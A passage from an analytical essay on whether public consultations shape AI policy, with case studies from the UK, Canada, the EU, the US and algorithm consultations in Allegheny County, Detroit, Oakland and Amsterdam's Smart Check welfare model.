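Several of the new commitments are also still vague. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, lists what the government has promised:

- The MHRA will publish draft guidance by December 2026 on how to handle devices that change after approval.
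- The government will "explore" letting promising tools into the health service earlier, under safeguards, while it gathers more evidence.
- A full plan for carrying out all 44 recommendations will follow by spring 2027.

The Commission's first recommendation, on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them, will go to another consultation next year. When the government accepted the report, it had implemented very little of it by the standard of the Spanish researchers, who counted only action.

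The Commission may still have had some influence. The MHRA used the Commission's advice to choose the themes for the third phase of its AI Airlock, a scheme for testing how to regulate AI devices. If the agency had previously planned different themes, the Commission changed those plans. The plan due in spring 2027 will allow a better test. Researchers can compare it with the MHRA's plans from before September 2025 to see which measures are new, then check whether the Commission or someone else thought of them.

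### A deadline with no penalty

The other body was Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its members come from both houses, but outsiders supplied its evidence in more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on September 14, the committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator, and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, counted 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions and a duty on developers and the organizations that use their systems to check for risks.

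The government had two months to respond. On November 17, three days after the deadline, a group of rights organizations wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to complain that no response had appeared. None had appeared by early December either.

What happened to the two bodies' recommendations fits the pattern in the Spanish towns. The Commission had support inside the government and asked for changes that the regulator could largely make itself. The committee wanted a new law, a new public body and new burdens on an industry that ministers were counting on for growth. Its proposals challenged existing policy, cost money and had no department obviously eager to carry them out. They also needed agreement across a government that had taken office only in July, so the delay may partly reflect how hard the questions were, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

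The delay does show how little a duty to respond can achieve without a penalty. The two-month limit is a convention between the government and Parliament. A minister who misses it may get a critical letter or face difficult questions from the committee, but loses no money or powers, and no pending decision has to wait. Ministers will answer on time anyway when they welcome the recommendations, because they get good publicity for it. If they dislike the recommendations, they must either promise something they don't want to do or refuse in public and give reasons. Not replying is then easier, so the duty is weakest when participants need it most.

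A legal duty is harder to ignore than a recommendation. After most creative industries rejected the government's preferred approach to AI and copyright, Parliament used the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to require ministers to report on their progress. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) notes that the government laid its report on March 18, 2026. If it hadn't, someone could have asked a court to order it to comply. The musicians, authors and publishers behind the campaign were also much better organized than most people harmed by an algorithm, so the legal duty may not be the only reason the government reported. Ministers could also meet that duty in full without resolving the copyright dispute, because it only required a report.

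## Do government consultations on AI policy change the policy?

Britain's copyright dispute began with an open consultation, in which a government publishes questions and anyone can reply. Canada's open consultation on its national AI strategy is unusually easy to follow because the government published the questions, the answers, its own summary and the resulting strategy within nine months.

### Canada's thirty-day sprint

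When Evan Solomon became Canada's AI minister in 2025, the country had no AI law. The previous government's bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had died that January when the parliamentary session ended, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Solomon said early on that the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. On September 26 he announced a "national sprint" to consult the public and experts. The public could answer 26 questions online from October 1 to 31, while a task force of 28 experts wrote reports on assigned themes.

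Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) called its consultation on Canada's next AI strategy the largest public consultation in its history. ISED's official summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), reports more than 11,300 respondents and 64,600 answers. Most of the 26 questions were about how to speed up AI. One asked what support would make Canadian AI companies "own the podium". Three concerned safety and public trust, including one that asked what regulations Canada needed. None of the 26 asked whether Canada should do without AI in some areas.

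Critics objected almost at once. Teresa Scassa, a law professor, writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government added a Black member, a law student, only after Black academics complained that the task force had none. In an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), critics asked for a later deadline, a more representative task force and survey questions that were less leading. They refused to take part in what they called an attempt "to claim public legitimacy for an outcome already decided". More than 160 organizations and experts signed the letter, according to *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), an announcement by ICLMG, a coalition of civil liberties groups.

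Some of the critics then ran their own consultation, the People's Consultation on AI, from January to March 2026. It drew 65 submissions (Future of Good, *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*), which the lawyer Cynthia Khoo emailed to the prime minister on March 30 (Khoo 2026, *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI*). The number is a poor measure of support, since a submission could come from a whole neighborhood group. The boycott denied the government the critics' endorsement, but it also kept many of the best-informed objections out of the official record, so ministers could cite 11,300 responses without having to mention the 65 submissions.

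The government had a case for hurrying. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) argues that countries that lead in AI will shape markets and technical standards, and that Canada is falling behind in adopting AI. About 8% of Canada's small and medium-sized businesses had adopted it, compared with 26% in Germany. A longer consultation also doesn't guarantee a bigger response. An earlier one, on AI in the federal public service, ran from May to October 2024 and produced just over 300 submissions and consultations, according to the Government of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*.

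Scassa replies that short deadlines favor people with time and staff, and that a large total can't show who was missing. The argument for speed also looks weaker in hindsight. The open letter had asked for a three-month extension to February 2, 2026, which turned out to be the day the government published its summary. Solomon had planned to publish the strategy by the end of 2025, but even without the extension it came out five months late, on June 4, 2026.

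### What the strategy kept

Since the summary lists what respondents wanted, we can compare some of their demands with the final strategy:

| What respondents asked for | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|
| Strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties | No AI-specific law; promised bills on privacy and online safety, with protections for chatbot users |
| Strict liability laws | No new liability law for AI; a promise to hold those responsible for online harms accountable |
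| Independent audits and certification based on risk | A certification program for trustworthy products; $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate models |
| Opt-in consent and fair pay for creators | $50 million to help creators use AI "on their own terms" |
| Computing facilities under Canadian control | A public supercomputer, and $700 million more to give smaller companies affordable computing |
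| AI literacy for everyone | Free entry-level training for all Canadians |

The last two rows would raise an acceptance rate, but they are weak evidence of influence. *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, a report by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, noted that much of the summary matched what Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney had already advocated, including Canadian-controlled computing. Demands that would have put new legal duties on AI companies were much less successful. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, points out that certification is voluntary and that the strategy would not require companies to disclose which works they trained their models on. Without that information, creators can't easily tell whether anyone has used their work, let alone ask for payment.

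As in the Spanish towns, proposals the government already liked did best. Solomon nevertheless calls the strategy "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted" in his preface.

The government wasn't obliged to do what respondents asked, and it had reasons not to treat their answers as a vote. Respondents chose to take part, and 35% of the 1,860 who named their sector worked in technology. Geist wants a transparency law but thinks the government could still justify dropping a broad AI act like the EU's, which few other countries have copied. But ministers can't easily argue that the consultation exaggerated the demand for rules. In The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost cites a survey in which 75% of Canadians expected the government to regulate AI.

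The strategy acknowledges the public's doubts but treats them mainly as an obstacle to adoption. It reports that 36% of Canadians think AI is harmful to society and 34% think it is good, then names low literacy and low trust as the main constraints on its use. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* quotes a similar, earlier recommendation from task force member Joelle Pineau, of the Canadian AI company Cohere: "we must aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment". Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher at York University, objected in The Walrus that the government was trying to cure dissent instead of understanding it. The approach resembles the therapy rung of Arnstein's ladder.

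There are a few signs that the public had some effect. Safety was fifth of the eight themes in the consultation, but protecting Canadians comes first among the strategy's six pillars. Respondents may have moved it up, but so may news of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The shooting happened between the consultation and the strategy, and it emerged that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account. Nobody outside the government can separate the two influences without a draft of the strategy from before October 2025.

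The government also seems to have improved its procedure. In July 2026 it opened a second consultation, on AI transparency, and ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) gave people a discussion paper and two months to respond. The topics include information about how companies develop their systems and ways to track serious AI incidents, so respondents may yet get some of what the strategy left out. But they have gained no lasting role. In October, AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society* called for permanent civil society seats on the prime minister's new AI council, a year after other critics had made much the same complaint about the task force.

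### How a summary loses an objection

Few ministers will read 64,600 answers, so what they learn from the consultation depends on whoever writes the summary. ISED gave much of that work to four large language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which helped sort the answers into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the results at several stages, then drafted the summary from the models' output, copying some of it directly.

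ISED says this saved months and sorted at least 90% of responses correctly. It consulted outside researchers, who suggested how to use the task force's reports to look for "meaningful minority opinions". It also published the public's answers and the task force's reports, which Scassa thinks should become standard practice.

The 90% figure allows for about 6,500 misfiled answers, which could include every answer that raised a particular objection. Suppose 3% of answers asked schools to keep chatbots out of classrooms, and the models filed all of them under "AI literacy". The success rate could still be 97%, but the results would not show the objection. The political scientist Attard-Frost complains in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that ISED didn't disclose its prompts, its thresholds or how its staff checked the results, so outsiders can't rule out errors of this kind.

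A summary can also lose an objection even when every answer is sorted correctly. ISED didn't report how many people held each view. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, BetaKit searched the published answers for keywords and found language about economic growth in 35.6% of entries, harms in 34.6%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. These are rough measures, because someone who mentions privacy isn't necessarily worried about it. Still, a reader of the official summary couldn't have known that harms came up about as often as growth.

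Merging opposite views under one heading does more damage. If one parent wants chatbots banned from schools and another wants teachers trained to use them, a summary can truthfully report that respondents "stressed responsible use in education". *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) compares the task force's 32 reports with the government's account of them. Some of the experts wanted regulation quickly, while others feared that broad rules would slow Canadian firms down. The government's account presented trust as a goal that everybody shared. Geist, a law professor, relied on two chatbots for the comparison, so it has some of the weaknesses of the method it criticizes. But Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser who looked through some of the reports, also found that the experts mostly agreed on the problems and disagreed on the remedies.

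Scassa found that the summary's conclusion presented the public's demands as weaker than its body did. In the body, respondents wanted "strict regulation" and "penalties for non-compliance". In the conclusion, they wanted "regulatory clarity", and there was "general consensus" on certification standards, audits and literacy programs. The conclusion still included a call for strict liability laws, in a passage on security.

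Geist and Scassa describe distortions in different directions. The summary hid the doubts of experts who opposed broad regulation, and it toned down the demands of members of the public who wanted more regulation. This looks more like a habit of removing conflict than a plot against regulation. The habit suits a government whatever it decides, because ministers don't have to explain whose views they rejected if nobody appears to have disagreed.

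Civil servants wrote bland summaries long before they had language models, and agency records can filter out objections without any software. Scassa observes that the software adds an impression of scientific rigor. The best protection in Canada was the published data, which allowed Geist to publish his comparison the same week as the summary without having to request the documents.

### Why Britain dropped its preferred option

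Britain's consultation on copyright and AI drew about 11,500 responses, about as many as Canada's, and the British government did change its position. The change is easy to see because the government had stated its position in advance. In December 2024, ministers set out several options for the use of copyrighted work in AI training and said they preferred to let developers train on material they could lawfully access unless the owner opted out.

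A year later, the government reported in its progress statement that 88% of online survey respondents wanted developers to need a license in every case, while 3% chose the government's preferred option. In March 2026, ministers said in the report Parliament had required that they no longer had a preferred option.

The 88% figure is a weak explanation for the government's retreat. Ministers could have discounted it as a poor measure of public opinion, because musicians, writers and photographers had far more reason to reply than people who might benefit from cheaper AI. The retreat also began long before the government published the count. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said publicly that he regretted naming a preferred option.

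By then the creative industries were applying pressure outside the consultation. On its last day, national newspapers ran the same protest on their front pages. Hundreds of artists, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, signed a letter to the prime minister. The House of Lords then repeatedly amended the government's data bill to make AI companies disclose what they trained on. The government could overturn those votes in the Commons, but each round delayed the bill, and it eventually accepted the reporting duty.

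The courts probably mattered less. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, but dropped its central claim about training during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled mostly for Stability AI. That judgment gave ministers less reason to retreat, but they did so afterwards.

The consultation probably helped the campaign by giving it a date, a target and later an embarrassing figure, while the pressure on the government came from Parliament and the industry. The creative industries also had an easier task than Canada's critics. British copyright law already gave them rights over their work, so they only had to stop a change, whereas Canada's critics needed the government to write a new law and had no bill to delay. The creative industries still haven't obtained the stronger licensing and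 disclosure rules that most respondents wanted.

### Separate meetings for the companies in Europe

The European Union went much further than an online survey when it developed its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Signing the code is one way for companies that provide these models to show that they comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office organized nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere into a plenary and four working groups. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Participants could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out in July 2025.

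Model providers also had workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, criticized this arrangement in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), arguing that companies could discuss the text in detail while civil society groups competed for a few minutes in large online meetings. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to providers, who would have to apply it. It also promised the other participants minutes. The justification is partly reasonable, since a company knows better than a charity whether it can run a given test. But minutes don't let anyone answer a company's claim before the drafters have acted on it.

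The published drafts moved somewhat in the companies' favor. Large-scale discrimination was on an early list of risks that providers of the most powerful models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. The final code names four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It also requires them to look for other risks, taking fundamental rights into account. This partly addressed the objections, but discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

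Comparing drafts doesn't show who caused the changes. The chairs may have decided for themselves that a provider can't judge the risk of discrimination without knowing whether a customer will use the model for hiring or for writing poems. The American government was also pressing the Commission to go easier on American companies. The workshops are therefore good evidence that access was unequal, but weaker evidence that influence was.

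The companies' strongest advantage may have been that they could refuse to sign. Meta did refuse, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A code that no major provider signed would have embarrassed the Commission, so the drafters had to keep the companies willing to sign. Canada's boycotters could also refuse to take part, but their government could publish a strategy without them.

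### Whose comments move American rules

Researchers in the United States can study many cases rather than one, because federal agencies have followed the same procedure for thousands of rules. Under this procedure, called "notice and comment", an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and then issues a final rule with its reasons. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant objection. The proposed rule gives researchers a baseline for measuring changes, as the first draft of a building project did in the Massachusetts planning hearings.

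Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee used this procedure to study 40 rules from four federal agencies in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Most of the rules were on subjects that got little public attention. They coded about 1,700 comments by whether the writer wanted more regulation or less, then checked which way each final rule had moved. Businesses and their associations wrote more than half of the comments, and public interest groups wrote about 6%. Final rules tended to move toward what business commenters wanted, more strongly where businesses supplied a larger share of the comments. Yackee and Yackee found no comparable effect for other commenters.

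The finding doesn't prove that agencies favor businesses as such. Companies can afford lawyers and engineers who point out that a deadline is unworkable or a cost estimate is wrong, and an agency that fears a lawsuit has good reason to fix these problems. An agency may also have planned a change before the comments arrived. Public interest groups may do better on a rule that gets wide news coverage than they did on these 40 rules.

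Using the proposed rule as the baseline also has a weakness, because much of the bargaining happens before the proposal. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied federal rules on toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). They found that before the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule, industry had more than a hundred times as many recorded contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. If those contacts shaped the proposals, a study that measures only later changes will understate industry's influence.

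Much of federal AI policy never goes through this procedure. In early 2025, the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. OpenAI and Google argued that developers should be free to train on copyrighted material, and many artists and writers argued the opposite. The plan, published that July, didn't deal with copyright. Because the plan was a statement of policy and not a regulation, the White House didn't have to explain the omission or how it had used the comments.

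### When most of the responses are fake

Officials who count the opinions in a consultation also have to know that people wrote the responses. In 2023 the British government asked for views on stopping young people from ever starting to smoke and on restricting vapes. It received 118,756 responses and classified 77% of them as fraudulent submissions by bots. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, reports that almost all of these opposed restrictions on vapes. The health department excluded them, leaving fewer than 28,000 responses.

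If 70% of the remaining responses had favored a restriction and all of the fraudulent ones had opposed it, the raw count would have shown only 16% in favor. Whoever ran the bots could have made a large majority look like a small minority.

Researchers who studied the case believe it was the first large-scale automated interference in a formal consultation on public health. The US Federal Communications Commission had already faced this problem in 2017, when it received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, and a single college student had generated 7.7 million opposing it. Many of the early fakes were easy to spot because they repeated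 the same text, but a language model can now give each invented citizen a different job, grievance and writing style.

Filtering can also remove genuine responses. If a charity gives thousands of supporters the same paragraph to send, software that looks for repetition could reject them all. The department that decides which responses are fraudulent may also be the one whose plan they oppose. In the British case, few people complained because the department had good grounds and the excluded responses opposed a policy that health experts widely supported. An agency with an unpopular plan could misuse the same power. ISED's account of its method in Canada mentions "cleaning" the answers but describes no check for automated ones, although most respondents took part as individuals through an online form.

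Officials can avoid part of the problem by not counting comments. A comment that identifies a mistake in a draft rule is useful however many people send it, even if a machine wrote it. To find out how many people support a policy, a government would do better to survey a random sample, which bots can't join by filling in a form. Neither method makes ministers act on what they learn, but they couldn't present 11,300 self-selected replies as public opinion.

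## What happened when agencies consulted the public about an algorithm?

The public's influence is easier to trace on a single algorithm than on a national AI strategy. An agency either uses the algorithm or doesn't, whereas a strategy contains so many decisions that almost any respondent can claim credit for one. Officials in Allegheny County, Detroit, Oakland and Amsterdam all heard from outsiders about software for scoring or monitoring residents, but gave them very different roles in the decision.

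In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) compared the three American cases using 22 documents, including contracts, ordinances and evaluations. The Amsterdam case is the most fully documented of the four because the city gave journalists its code, test results and internal papers.

| | Allegheny County | Detroit | Oakland | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Risk score for child-welfare calls | Face recognition for police | Any surveillance technology | Model that picks welfare applications to investigate |
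| When people had a say | During development | After police had the software | Before the city council approves it | During development |
| What they could decide | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, but the council must consider their advice first | Nothing |
| What they said | Asked about data sharing | Stop using it | A recommendation on each technology | Stop the project |
| What changed | Nothing on record | New rules, but the city renewed the contract | Agencies must justify each technology | The city removed some variables, and ended the project 20 months later |
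| Who made the final decision | The county | City council | City council | An alderman, then the city council |

### Allegheny County asked the professionals

When someone calls Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline to report a child in danger, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the family a risk score, which helps staff decide whether to investigate. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the tool in August 2016. It later wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" throughout the project and mentioned six meetings.

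Three of those meetings took place early on to collect feedback from what the county called "key external stakeholders". The county's process evaluation names caseworkers, supervisors, agency leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that listed families among the participants, although the tool would score families. A counselor who works with poor parents may describe their problems well, but the county won't investigate the counselor's home, and the counselor's employer may depend on county contracts.

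Presenters told attendees that the tool would use only data the county already had. This addressed privacy but not whether the county should use such data to predict abuse. Poor families rely more on public services, so the county holds more records about them, and critics argue that the tool therefore treats poverty as a sign of danger. The county's ethical reviewers focused on accuracy and found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument.

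Hotline staff had more measurable influence than anyone at the meetings, because they could override the algorithm's score. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between county investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the workers' judgment cut it to 9%.

### Detroit heard from residents after buying the software

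Detroit's Project Green Light connects cameras at shops, gas stations and other businesses to the police. In 2017 the police added face recognition under a contract with DataWorks Plus. According to Pandey and Saxena, the police signed it without public input or the city council's approval. Residents who testified at later council hearings therefore had to persuade the city to give up a tool its police were already using, which is harder than persuading it not to buy one.

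On September 29, 2020, the council considered extending the contract. Tawana Petty, a local organizer, told the council that police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while "predominately white cities" were banning it. Council member James Tate defended the software on behalf of crime victims, who he said wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice, and the council extended the contract.

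In September 2019, after months of protest, the civilian board that oversees Detroit's police approved a policy that allowed face recognition only on still images and only for violent crimes and home invasions. Pandey and Saxena describe Detroit as a formal process that produced no change, which is too strong. They studied both the final policy and a draft from July 2019 but don't report comparing the two, which would be the natural way to look for the public's influence.

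The campaign also produced a 2021 Detroit ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys any new surveillance technology. The ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define and the council approves in closed session. Petty called this "a predictable slippery slope". Some exception is reasonable, since police looking for a kidnapped child can't wait for a hearing. But if the police can call a situation an emergency and then keep extending it, they can avoid the hearing whenever they expect to lose the vote.

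A lawsuit led to stricter limits than the hearings had. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and under a 2024 settlement the police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a match.

### Oakland made consultation a condition of approval

Oakland adopted its surveillance rules after residents organized against the Domain Awareness Center, a planned hub that would have combined surveillance feeds from across the city. The council then limited the center to the port and, in January 2016, created a Privacy Advisory Commission. Under a later ordinance, the council must consider the commission's recommendation before approving any surveillance technology. It must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that the city will protect civil liberties.

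Pandey and Saxena contrast the wording of this law with Allegheny County's description of its meetings. Allegheny reported having engaged the community, whereas Oakland can't lawfully approve a surveillance system without doing so, and the agency that wants the system has to justify it. The commission only advises, so Arnstein would have put it on a low rung. But its advice, like that of the planning board in Cambridge, goes to someone whose permission the applicant needs.

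Their evidence for the commission's power is mostly the text of the ordinance, and they don't name a technology that it stopped. In July 2019, on the commission's recommendation, Oakland's council banned the city from using face recognition, a year before Detroit renewed its contract. That is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because San Francisco had passed a similar ban two months earlier and Oakland might have followed without a commission.

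The commission has nine volunteers and, at least in its early years, had no full-time staff to get information out of city departments. In 2021 Secure Justice, a nonprofit run by the commission's chair, sued the city, alleging that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had asked for. These are one side's claims, but they resemble the complaint of New York's task force, which couldn't find out which algorithms the city used and, unlike Oakland's volunteers, had no law to sue under.

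Oakland's ordinance also has an emergency exception, which the ordinance's own supporters criticized as a way for police to evade the law. So the exception alone can't explain why Oakland's residents did better than Detroit's. It probably matters more that Oakland's law came before many of the purchases it covered, while Detroit's came four years after the contract that provoked it.

### Amsterdam took out age and kept the model

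Amsterdam's case most closely resembles that of the welfare agency with the six evening meetings. The city had long relied on caseworkers to decide which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over flagging applications from the caseworkers. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors.

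The Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes how Amsterdam tried to do better. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, tested it for bias and paid the consultancy Deloitte to review it. It also consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others that could advise the city on welfare whether or not the city asked.

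City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the fall of 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists. The council still distrusted it after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also objected that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on residents without democratic control.

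In response to the objection to age, the city removed that variable and others that were potentially discriminatory. The resulting model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city didn't follow the advice to stop, and the council withdrew from the project.

Removing variables did not remove bias. The model never used nationality, but other information can stand in for it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the city's first test on real applications. The model flagged about 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, about 14 of them wrongly, and about 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch citizenship, about 18 of them wrongly.

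These figures show bias in both directions, depending on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation (18% against 14%), but the model was wrong more often when it flagged Dutch applicants (14 of 35, or 40%, against 18 of 53, or 34%). City officials decided to equalize the first measure, knowing that this could leave other measures unequal. Their choice was sensible, but it was also a moral judgment that benefit recipients could have helped to make without knowing how to program.

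The city then gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, which removed most of the difference between nationalities. In 2023 it tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

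The city's research platform gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and made fewer false accusations. The two accounts may disagree partly because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two methods on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because it published its figures and code, although it had to rely on the city to run the tests on private data.

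### Who stopped Smart Check?

In late November 2023, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. The city council agreed on April 17, 2024. The Participation Council had asked for this 20 months earlier. On its platform, the city says that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in the development phase and that the city council's concerns in the end reflected those of the Participation Council.

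The Participation Council can reasonably claim credit for changes to the model, since the city and the journalists both say that its objections led to the removal of variables. The city might have removed age anyway, because it was consulting many lawyers, auditors and ethicists just after a national scandal. But no one has shown that it planned to, and the dated versions of the model would be the place to check.

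Its claim to the decision to stop is much weaker. Four things might have led to that decision:

- The Participation Council's advice was on record from March 2022, and the city went ahead with testing and a live pilot regardless.
- Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned since early 2023 that the model had problems no technical change could fix. The city went ahead despite him too. In early November 2023 he formally recommended ending the project, and this time the alderman stopped it within weeks.
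- The bias results came between de Zwart's two warnings. The team had known from the start that it would have to cancel the project if it couldn't correct the bias.
- Party politics affected what the alderman did with those results. Staff wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said that if a pilot had shown enormous bias, other parties "would have rightly criticized" him.

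The bias results probably mattered most, because the same advice failed before they came out and succeeded afterwards. Politics mattered next, since the results alone hadn't persuaded the project's own staff to give up. The alderman's explanation is a rare public admission that an expected political reaction influenced a decision. The Participation Council may have made that reaction more likely, because a party attacking the pilot could cite a letter from benefit recipients who had opposed it from the beginning. If the debates show councillors using the letter this way, it had more influence than it appears. Councillors raising similar concerns wouldn't be enough to prove that influence, because they and the benefit recipients had lived through the same childcare scandal.

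The Participation Council could improve Smart Check but had no power to stop it. If the pilot had found no bias and caught more errors, the city would very likely have expanded the model despite the council's objection, which was based on privacy and proportionality as well as discrimination.

Ending the project didn't give benefit recipients what they most wanted either. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet said the council had always thought the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on the cost of living, the burden of paperwork and officials' distrust of applicants. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had set out only to find bad applications more fairly, and De Zwart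 asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

The Participation Council no longer existed when the city council voted on Smart Check in April 2024. The city executive had proposed abolishing it on December 12, 2023, about two weeks after the alderman stopped the pilot, and the city council had agreed in January. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the repeal, cites an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly. There is no evidence that the city was punishing the Participation Council for its advice, though the timing looks suspicious. The alderman had just done what the Participation Council wanted by stopping the pilot.

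Dutch law requires municipalities to involve welfare recipients in how they run the system, so Amsterdam had to find another way to do this. For a year it consulted their organizations without a formal body. In January 2025 it created an Advisory Council under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The regulation's two stated aims are to improve how the city carries out the welfare laws and to increase support for that work. The second aim is legitimation, which governments rarely write into their rules.

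The new council can also advise without being asked, and the executive must expressly consider any advice that arrives on time. City staff help with research and writing. But the executive appoints the members, and the rules bar anyone who served on the old council. Officially, this is a term limit to give others a turn, but it also prevents members who had spent months questioning Smart Check's developers from applying what they learned to the next model. An amendment that October, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), let the executive appoint people who are neither welfare recipients nor their representatives. The city aims to keep at least six of the twelve seats for those two groups.

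### The "legibility trap"

Pandey and Saxena think agencies' records help to explain why participation so often changes so little. They borrow from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify society to make it "legible", for example by giving everyone a fixed surname so that tax collectors can keep a list. In the same way, an agency turns a public meeting into attendance figures, themes and a log of changes. They call the result a legibility trap, and it has three parts:

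1. The agency can account only for participation that it has recorded.
2. It chooses the categories for those records before anyone speaks.
3. The most threatening things people say, such as "don't use this at all", don't fit the categories and drop out.

For example, the welfare agency's form might have one box for suggested improvements and another for the agency's response. A claimant's suggestion that the agency ask for fewer documents fits in the first box. If a claimant says that nobody should score poor people for fraud, the form has no place for that objection, so the clerk writes "concerns about fairness", and the agency answers with a bias test. This can happen without anyone lying, even if the clerk agrees with the claimant. Pandey and Saxena stress that the trap doesn't depend on bad faith and conclude that sincere or skillful facilitation can't fix it.

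Canada's summary of its AI consultation described demands for penalties as a wish for "regulatory clarity". The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry for Smart Check, marks the model as out of use but still says that it assesses applications better and treats groups more equally than caseworkers do. The entry describes the plan for the pilot but omits the poor results and the Participation Council's advice to stop.

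But the four cases give the theory only modest support, because participants' lack of authority is enough to explain most of what happened. Families' objections are missing from Allegheny County's records, but apparently because families weren't invited to the meetings, which perfect minutes wouldn't have changed. In Detroit, the council heard Petty's demand to stop and voted against it. Pandey and Saxena's source for his speech is a local radio station's report that quotes it directly. In Amsterdam, which they didn't study, the Participation Council put its refusal in a letter, and the city's own research platform reports it clearly. The city still went ahead, because the letter didn't bind it.

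The method can't separate these explanations. Pandey and Saxena picked the three cases to show different forms of the trap, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but they don't report how often they initially agreed. That matters most for their judgments about what a document left out, which they based on community documents, testimony and news reports from the time. An official report can also omit an objection that officials discussed at length in private.

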